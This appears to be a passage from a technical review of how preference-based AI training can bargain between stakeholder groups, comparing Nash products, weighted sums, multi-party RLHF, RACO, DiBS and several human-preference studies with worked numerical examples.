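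If a developer maximized the Nash product over the same set, with random choice as the disagreement point, two problems would arise. A model with all its parameters at zero chooses at random, so it would give everyone zero gain. Two people with exactly opposite preferences could also never both gain, because anything better than a coin toss for one is worse for the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid both problems by maximizing a weighted sum, but they take its weights as given.

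The loop can start by raising the smallest gain until every gain is positive, then switch to the weights αᵢ/gᵢ. Which gain is smallest depends on the units of reward, but if training later finds the maximum of the product, the units affect only the path training takes and not the final result.

The early weights will still be erratic. If a group's true gain is 0.02 and the estimate could be off by 0.01, an exponent of 0.5 gives a weight anywhere from 17 to 50. The developer could cap the weights until the gains are well above their margins of error. Adding a small constant to every gain would also prevent division by zero, but it would lower each group's disagreement payoff by that constant, and the groups' units may not be comparable.

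Researchers who train one network on several tasks avoid the problem in another way. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes how Navon and colleagues treat each update to the network's parameters as a separate bargain between the tasks. The feasible set is every update up to a certain size, and the disagreement point is no update. At the start of training, some small update usually helps every task, so the bargain has a solution.

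For groups of users, bargaining over each update solves a different problem from the loop, because the disagreement point moves with the model. If the groups are dividing conversations and the initial model splits them 80/20, no update helps both groups, so the split stays at 80/20. The loop, with refusal as the disagreement policy, would move it to 50/50. The method therefore preserves any advantage a group has in the initial model.

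### What comparisons can reveal

Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, choices depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 100 to a group's reward for every answer leaves all its choice probabilities unchanged, so no amount of comparison data can rule out the extra 100.

The constant in each group's reward doesn't matter if the disagreement policy answers the same prompts as the model. It then appears in both Vᵢ and dᵢ and cancels when we subtract them, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. The Nash solution also doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. If the Bradley–Terry model is right for each group, comparisons therefore provide everything needed to compute the bargain except the exponents and the choice of disagreement policy.

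A weighted sum of learned rewards requires the rewards to be on a comparable scale across groups. The reward model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. If group B's annotators are in a hurry and make more mistakes, their fitted rewards may shrink by half, and an equally weighted sum then gives group B half the influence it should have. The Nash solution stays the same when one group's rewards are rescaled in this way.

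Only a uniform change of scale cancels, though. If a group's members disagree, pooling their comparisons compresses large reward differences more than small ones, which can change the bargain. The consistency of people's choices may also be a poor measure of the utilities Nash used, which come from choices between lotteries. Someone may pick the better of two answers every time because the difference is obvious, even if it hardly matters to her.

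Refusal can serve as the disagreement policy because annotators can compare it with other responses. Its value is hard to estimate if nearly everyone prefers any answer to a refusal. A group that chooses the answer 99.9% of the time has a reward difference of 6.9, and one that does so 99.99% of the time has a difference of 9.2. In 1,000 comparisons, the first group would choose the refusal about once and the second probably not at all. The two groups would be hard to tell apart from the data, although the second group's gain is a third larger.

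A developer can't infer the value of having no model from comparisons between answers. Suppose two groups feel the same way about every pair of answers, but one would lose ten times as much if the developer withdrew the model. Their comparison data would be identical. To tell the groups apart, the developer has to ask about withdrawal directly, for example by asking what risk of losing the model people would accept in return for better answers.

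### Multi-party RLHF

Zhong and colleagues learn a reward for each party and then select one policy for everyone. The policy can maximize the product of the parties' values (with equal exponents), the average of those values, or the smallest value.

Zhong and colleagues assume that each party's reward is a weighted sum of known features plus a constant C₀, which is the same for all parties and large enough to keep every value positive. The Nash version therefore uses zero as everyone's disagreement payoff, although this payoff doesn't correspond to any policy. Comparisons can't determine C₀ because it cancels from each one, and the researchers acknowledge that different choices of C₀ can lead to different policies.

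For example, suppose that before adding C₀, policy P is worth 0.9 to one party and −0.5 to the other, while policy Q is worth 0.1 to each. If C₀ is 1.1, the products are 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 for P and 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 for Q, so Q is chosen. If C₀ is 3, the products are 3.9 × 2.5 = 9.75 for P and 3.1 × 3.1 = 9.61 for Q, so P is chosen. Raising C₀ has the same effect as making disagreement worse for every party by the same amount, and it moves the Nash solution towards the policy that maximizes the equally weighted sum.

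Fixing C₀ also makes the result depend on the scale of the learned rewards. With C₀ at 3, doubling the second party's learned rewards changes the products to 7.8 and 9.92, so Q again has the larger product. An appendix mentions a version that subtracts a separate zero point for each party, as the training loop does, but the guarantees are for a fixed constant.

Those guarantees concern how much data the method needs. The developer must know which party made each comparison, the parties must answer honestly, and their rewards must all vary along the same r directions in a space of d features. The method estimates these directions from everyone's data together. It then judges each policy by the least favourable rewards that are still consistent with the data, which guards against policies that look good only because of estimation error. With M parties and n comparisons from each, the welfare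 of the chosen policy falls short of the best by at most a constant times

C* √((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. C* is larger when the data say less about the answers that the best policy would give. The bound is the same for all three welfare rules, so a developer can choose between them on ethical grounds without expecting to need more data for one than for another.

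Sharing data between parties improves the bound only when there are many of them. Learning each reward separately replaces the terms in r with roughly d, so the shared method does better only if the number of parties, M, is well above r² log d. With 4,096 features and five shared directions, this requires more than about 200 parties, ignoring constant factors. The result is therefore likely to be of little help to a developer with only a handful of stakeholder groups.

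Zhong and colleagues tested the method in small simulations, not on language models. One simulation had 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts, and nine possible answers to each prompt. Their method came closer to the best Nash welfare than learning each reward separately or pooling the data. Pooling remained far from the best policy even with 3,000 or more comparisons per party, and giving every party equal total weight in the pool didn't fix this.

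### Conflicting objectives in language models

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with RACO, a method that balances objectives such as the quality and brevity of a summary, using weights that the user chooses. Each objective has its own set of comparisons between answers and its own DPO loss, which falls as the model learns to favour the preferred answers.

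The simplest approach adds up the gradients of the losses, each multiplied by its user weight. When the gradients conflict, a step in the resulting direction can improve one objective and harm another. CAGrad, an earlier technique, uses a nearby direction that does better for whichever objective would improve least. Chen and colleagues found that this correction could go too far towards an objective the user cares little about, so RACO caps each objective's weight in the correction at its user weight.

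Training provably converges towards points where no small change would improve every objective. At these points the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is also zero. The correction can therefore change the path training takes and which of these points the model reaches, but the user's weights still determine where training can stop.

The better summary was also the longer one in 60% of the 92,858 examples in the summary data. When quality had a weight of 0.8, RACO improved both quality and brevity on Llama 3.1, while the two rival methods improved only quality. In a safety test on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the rivals, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO's win rate ranged from 43% to 79% across 24 match-ups and was above 50% in 18 of them. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 prompts, so several of the narrower results could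 be due to chance.

RACO's weights multiply losses, which measure how well the model's probabilities fit a set of comparisons, not how much anyone benefits, so they aren't welfare weights. RACO also has no disagreement point. The reference model appears in each loss, but the convergence results don't guarantee that every objective will end up better than it was under that model. A developer could give each stakeholder group its own loss and set each weight to the group's exponent divided by its gain, but would still need reward models or surveys to measure the gains.

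### Bargaining from preferred directions

People may be unable or unwilling to put a number on every outcome. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, study a mediator who knows only the direction each party would like to move from the current proposal. They write the usual Nash solution as an iterative procedure that divides each party's gradient by that party's gain. This is the training loop's update with equal exponents. They prove that no procedure can always find the Nash solution from directions alone.

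In their example, two parties choose a number x between 0 and 1. The first party's cost is x², the second's is (x − 1)², and failing to agree costs each of them 1. The Nash solution is x = 1/2. If the first party's cost is x⁴ instead, it still wants to move towards 0 and the second party towards 1, but the Nash solution is now about 0.60. A mediator who sees only which direction each party wants to move can't tell the two cases apart. RLHF data have the same problem unless the frequency of people's choices reveals the strength of their preferences, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

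DiBS, the method Gupta and colleagues propose, multiplies each party's direction by the distance to its favourite outcome before adding the two. This leads to 1/2 in both cases. Without the multiplication, the directions would cancel everywhere and the mediator would stay wherever she started. The result doesn't change if someone exaggerates or distorts her utilities in a way that preserves her ranking of outcomes. DiBS converges if each party's cost is smooth and strongly convex.

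DiBS compares distances instead of utilities. If every party always wants to move straight towards its favourite outcome, DiBS selects the average of the favourites. That may be sensible when the parties are choosing a physical location. But the distance between two settings of a language model's parameters has no obvious meaning for the people who use the model, and measuring the parameters differently would change the outcome.

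The method also ignores disagreement payoffs. Suppose the first party's loss is only 0.2 if the parties fail to agree. DiBS still selects x = 1/2, which gives that party a loss of 0.25, so it would do better without an agreement. Yet any x between 0 and about 0.44 would be better for both parties than no agreement.

Gupta and colleagues tested DiBS on ten agents arranging themselves on a plane and on investors sharing a portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks. In the second test, they estimated the directions from up to 10,000 comparisons per investor at every step. They needed more comparisons to reach the same accuracy when the portfolio had more stocks. They leave large-scale learning to future work.

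None of these methods calculates its weights from what the parties would actually get without an agreement.

| Method | Weights | Baseline | Tested on language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party RLHF (Zhong and colleagues) | Equal for all parties | A constant chosen by the designer | No, only in small simulations |
| Impact vectors (Wojtowicz and colleagues) | Welfare weights taken as given | A random choice between two options | On preference data that include language-model answers |
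| RACO (Chen and colleagues) | Chosen by the user, applied to losses | None | Yes, on models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| DiBS (Gupta and colleagues) | Distance to each party's favourite outcome | None | No |

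## Experiments comparing ways to aggregate preferences

A developer has to choose whether to train a model on a sum, a product or some other objective. One reason to prefer a rule would be that people think it produces better compromises. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested this by asking people to choose between proposals that a utilitarian sum and a Nash product would select.

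### What people call the best compromise

Each version of the survey had 102 participants, all US adults on the crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk. They imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and picked the "best compromise". Depending on the scenario, the proposals shortened waits or journeys, lengthened lives or cut the cost of a medical visit. In one example, a proposal would save one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another would save every group $51. The first had the larger sum of savings ($203 against $153), and the second had the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). The third proposal was worse by both rules.

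When the product and sum rules selected different proposals, participants who saw only the numbers chose the product rule's proposal in 116 of 216 answers (54%) and the sum rule's in 37 (17%). Guessing would give 33% for each. Other participants also saw charts, which showed the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both. The share of answers matching the product rule rose to between 67% and 76% with charts, even when the chart showed only the sum, while 11% to 18% matched the sum rule.

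These scenarios made the product's choice easy to like, because every benefit was worth 1, 51 or 101. With those values and equal groups, the rules strictly disagree only when the sum picks a proposal worth 1 to one group and 101 to each of the others, and the product picks one worth 51 to everybody. Participants may have been drawn to the larger product, the equal split or the protection of the worst-off group, and we can't tell which from their answers.

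Moore and colleagues have some evidence against the alternatives. A preregistered survey with values drawn at random from 1 to 101 showed the same trend. Participants also preferred the proposal chosen by the product to those chosen by a rule that helps the worst-off group most and by a sum with an inequality penalty of any size. But people found the numbers hard to use without charts. In the numbers-only version of the main survey, only 42% of answers picked the proposal that both the sum and the product favoured, fewer than picked the product's proposal when the two rules disagreed. This may be because an equal split is easy to spot without arithmetic.

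The study provides little evidence about welfare weights. The groups were the same size, so their exponents were equal. If everyone gains $51, the conversion formula gives equal welfare weights too, yet an equally weighted sum selects the other proposal. The conversion fails because it requires lotteries between proposals, and participants had to choose a single proposal. If they could have chosen a lottery, the product would have been largest with a 34% chance of the unequal proposal. The expected gains would then be $34 for the disadvantaged group and $68 for each of the other two, with welfare weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The answers are also consistent with a weighted sum, because anyone who gives the disadvantaged group more than half of the total weight would choose $51 for everyone.

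The two rules disagreed in only 0.8% of the possible scenarios with values of 1, 51 and 101, but in 17% of those with random values. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing data, the rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of values that bear on everyday dilemmas, and in 89 of 12,600 from Moral Machine, a collection of trolley problems. The researchers call these rates ballpark figures, since the results depend heavily on how one turns the data into numbers.

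### How language models answered

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written instructions for calculating the product, the sum, both or neither. When the two rules gave different answers, GPT-4 favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. The best model they tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are now dated.

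GPT-4 did worse when both rules favoured the same proposal. In the scenarios with values of 1, 51 and 101, it picked that proposal more often than chance only if the prompt explained how to calculate the product. With random values, it beat chance under every set of instructions. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models were closer to guessing. GPT-4 may therefore have recognized equal splits without applying the product consistently.

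A more recent study of heart transplants, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), included a test of whether language models can predict one person's trade-offs, which is a different skill from finding a compromise. Thirteen participants explained their choices in writing, and three models, including gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-6-luna, used those choices and explanations to predict further choices. The models' best accuracy was 79%, compared with 82% for a simple linear formula. With ten questions per person, that is a difference of four answers out of 130.

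### Averaging preferences about heart transplants

The main purpose of the heart-transplant study was to find out what people want from the US allocation system and to train a policy that delivers it. The 26 respondents, all from academic communities, compared pairs of possible results for the whole system. Each result was described by six measures: life years gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance each heart travels. Zilberstein and colleagues used about 40 comparisons per person to estimate how much priority each respondent gave to each measure.

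They scaled each respondent's six priorities to add up to one, then averaged each priority across respondents. Life years received an average priority of 0.37, waiting-list survival 0.28 and distance 0.04.

The scaling is harmless for one person, but it determines how much each person counts in an average across people. Everyone's utility runs from 0, when all six measures are at their worst, to 1, when all six are at their best. The average is therefore a utilitarian sum with range normalization and equal welfare weights, though perhaps no real policy could reach either end of the range.

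Scaling each person's priorities differently would have produced different weights. The algorithm that estimates these priorities also uses a second scaling, in which the squares of a person's priorities add up to one. The two scalings are equivalent for an individual but not for a group. Compared with someone who cares about only one measure, someone who cares equally about all six would count almost two and a half times as much under the second scaling as under the first. Gupta and colleagues similarly warn that in bargaining, adding up the parties' preferred directions at equal length resembles a utilitarian rule but can lead to unfair results.

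Zilberstein and colleagues trained a policy on the averaged utility and tested it in a simulation based on real data from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing US policy. But the score is the same average that the policy was trained to maximize, so it can't show that averaging is better than another rule. A policy trained on a Nash product would probably have scored lower on this measure, even if the Nash product were a better rule.

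The comparison with existing policy also depends little on the weights. The new policy does better on every measure except distance, with hearts travelling 731 miles on average instead of 610, so it would be the better choice under most plausible priorities. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most life years scored 92% without using the survey.

### The price of limits on harm

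Some people can do badly even when the average is good, so Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for such people in four datasets of human choices, using the impact vectors described earlier. They estimated each person's utility from their choices, again with random choice as the baseline.

The experiments compared the utilitarian optimum with pooled RLHF and with a *random dictatorship*, which answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. They also tested utilitarian rules with a welfare floor, a minimum that everyone must receive, but did not test a Nash product.

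| Choices about | People in the accuracy test | Choices predicted correctly | Average welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 88% | 15.7% |
| Charitable food distribution | 19 | 80% | 31.0% |
| Language-model responses | 2,387 | 75% | 26.0% |
| Trolley problems | 200 | 60% | 41.8% |

On the language-model responses, each of the three methods without a floor left some annotators worse off than random choice would. A floor prevented this but reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more. Wojtowicz and colleagues show the reduction in graphs but don't give a percentage. The losses in the table come from using random dictatorship, which has the advantage that nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences.

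Most of the loss from imposing a floor came from a few people who would otherwise have fallen below it. Removing one of them from the data would have made everyone else better off.

A floor raises the welfare weights of the people it protects. On the quarter-circle, a floor of 8 for group B moves the equally weighted sum's choice to (6, 8), as if B's weight were 1.33 times A's. The total falls only from 14.14 to 14, but from that point each further unit for B would lower the total by about a third of a unit. A Nash product also gives more weight to people who gain little, but a floor has no effect on anyone already above it.

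Wojtowicz and colleagues report welfare as a share of the utilitarian optimum, so the utilitarian rule scores 100% by definition, and a floor that changes average welfare can only lower it. Their measurements of individual harm are uncertain, so the study is stronger evidence that some people lose than of which people lose. They split each person's choices in half and used each half to estimate how much each participant's inclusion helps or hurts every other participant. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.90 for kidney allocation, but 0.39 for language-model responses and 0.08 for trolley problems.

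### A simulated negotiation over fairness

*Bargaining Over Bias* simulates 20 stakeholders negotiating a contract for an AI system over 150 rounds. The contract sets a fairness threshold, a weight on harm and an accuracy budget. The simulation compares four negotiation procedures, including a hybrid called Median-then-Nash, which uses medians to narrow the negotiation before Nash bargaining. The hybrid reached an agreement in every round, while a procedure requiring unanimity never did. The hybrid's average welfare score was 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone.

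The score is the sum of the stakeholders' satisfaction, whereas the Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains. If the score had been that product, no procedure choosing from the same contracts with the same disagreement point could have scored higher than the Nash solution.

The size of the gap is still puzzling. By Nash's independence axiom, narrowing the options can't change the solution as long as that solution remains available and the disagreement point stays the same. The median stage must therefore have excluded the Nash solution, changed the disagreement point or prevented some negotiations from failing, unless the simulated bargaining wasn't finding the Nash solution anyway. Failed negotiations alone could explain the whole gap. If plain Nash bargaining produced equally good contracts but broke down in 37% of rounds, and each breakdown scored zero, its average would be 2.54.

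If the hybrid helps people reach agreement, it is useful to a developer whatever they think of the Nash product. If it only moves the outcome towards a larger sum, it has no advantage for a developer who doesn't accept the sum as the goal. Either way, the stakeholders' preferences are part of the simulation's design, so the result may not carry over to real groups.

Artificial negotiators can also fail to reach a deal because they disagree about what counts as a good compromise. In several simulated environments, Stastny and colleagues found that learning agents committed to different welfare functions had difficulty bargaining over asymmetric problems. They contrast these agents with ones that can adapt to more than one welfare function.

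### Street ratings in Montreal

*Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) compared a formula for compromise with agreements that people reached. The study included 35 Montreal residents, among them wheelchair users, older people, LGBTQ people and immigrants. Twelve participants rated 20 streets from 1 to 4 for inclusivity, accessibility, aesthetics and practicality, first alone and then in focus groups that negotiated a shared rating. Discussion settled some factual disagreements, such as whether a street had a ramp, but disagreements about values often persisted. In a separate task, 17 participants ranked seven streets, which exposed conflicts that the rating scale had partly hidden.

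Mushkani and colleagues then built a prototype that starts from the plain average of six demographic groups' ratings. It gives more weight to groups whose ratings are far from the average, recalculates the score and repeats. LGBTQ participants rated the inclusivity of one street 3.0, while the other groups rated it between 1.7 and 2.0. The prototype increased their weight from 0.17 to 0.33, which raised the score from 2.07 to 2.22. The focus-group rating was 2.6.

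The paper cites Nash bargaining as a possible rule, but the prototype has no disagreement payoffs and sets its weights differently. With equal exponents, the Nash solution gives the largest welfare weight, in each party's own units, to whoever gains least, whereas the prototype gives the largest weight to whoever is furthest from the average in either direction. Here, that was the group that rated the street most highly. Groups also benefit twice from exaggerating, because an extreme rating pulls the average towards it and increases its group's weight.

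The prototype did no better than plain averaging at reproducing the ratings people agreed on in focus groups. Across 36 ratings for nine of the streets, the plain average was closer to the focus-group rating 18 times and the prototype 15 times, with three ties. Both were off by about 0.35 points on average. Both were furthest off on the accessibility of rue du Boree, which the focus group rated 1.0. The plain average was 2.48, and the prototype raised it to 2.71 because participants with disabilities had given a rating of 4.0.

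Using the focus groups as the standard favours whichever formula comes closest to the ratings the groups agreed on. This is a reasonable way to test whether weights predict agreement, although 12 participants are too few for a strong test. It doesn't measure fairness, because a group may settle on a rating because someone pointed out a missing ramp or because someone argued more forcefully than the rest.

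### Changing what happens without an agreement

None of the four studies of real people's preferences varied a disagreement payoff or measured what people lose when they fail to agree. Moore and colleagues kept the outside option fixed, though they cite earlier work in behavioural economics on the effect of the disagreement point. Wojtowicz and colleagues used random choice as the baseline for everyone's welfare and varied only the floors, which work like outside options. The aggregation rules in the heart-transplant and Montreal studies have no disagreement payoffs. The abstract of *Bargaining Over Bias* doesn't mention disagreement payoffs, though Nash bargaining requires them.

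This gap affects the interpretation of their main finding. Participants preferred the proposal that the Nash product selects if failing to agree means no savings. Suppose that failing to agree would instead raise the cost of a medical visit by $100 for every group. The unequal proposal would then bring gains of $101, $201 and $201, and the equal one would bring each group $151. The unequal proposal would have the larger product, about 4.1 million against 3.4 million, so the Nash product and the sum of gains would both select it.

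Improving the fallback of only some groups can have the same effect. If the two groups that do well under the unequal proposal would each save $45 without an agreement, the unequal proposal gives gains of 1, 56 and 56, and the equal one gives gains of 51, 6 and 6. The unequal proposal again has the larger product, 3,136 against 1,836.

A researcher could test both versions on participants with little change to the survey. If people switched to the unequal proposal, that would be evidence that they take disagreement payoffs into account roughly as the Nash product does. If they still chose $51 for everyone, the original result would look more like a preference for equal benefits, and it would give a developer no reason to base welfare weights on impasse costs.
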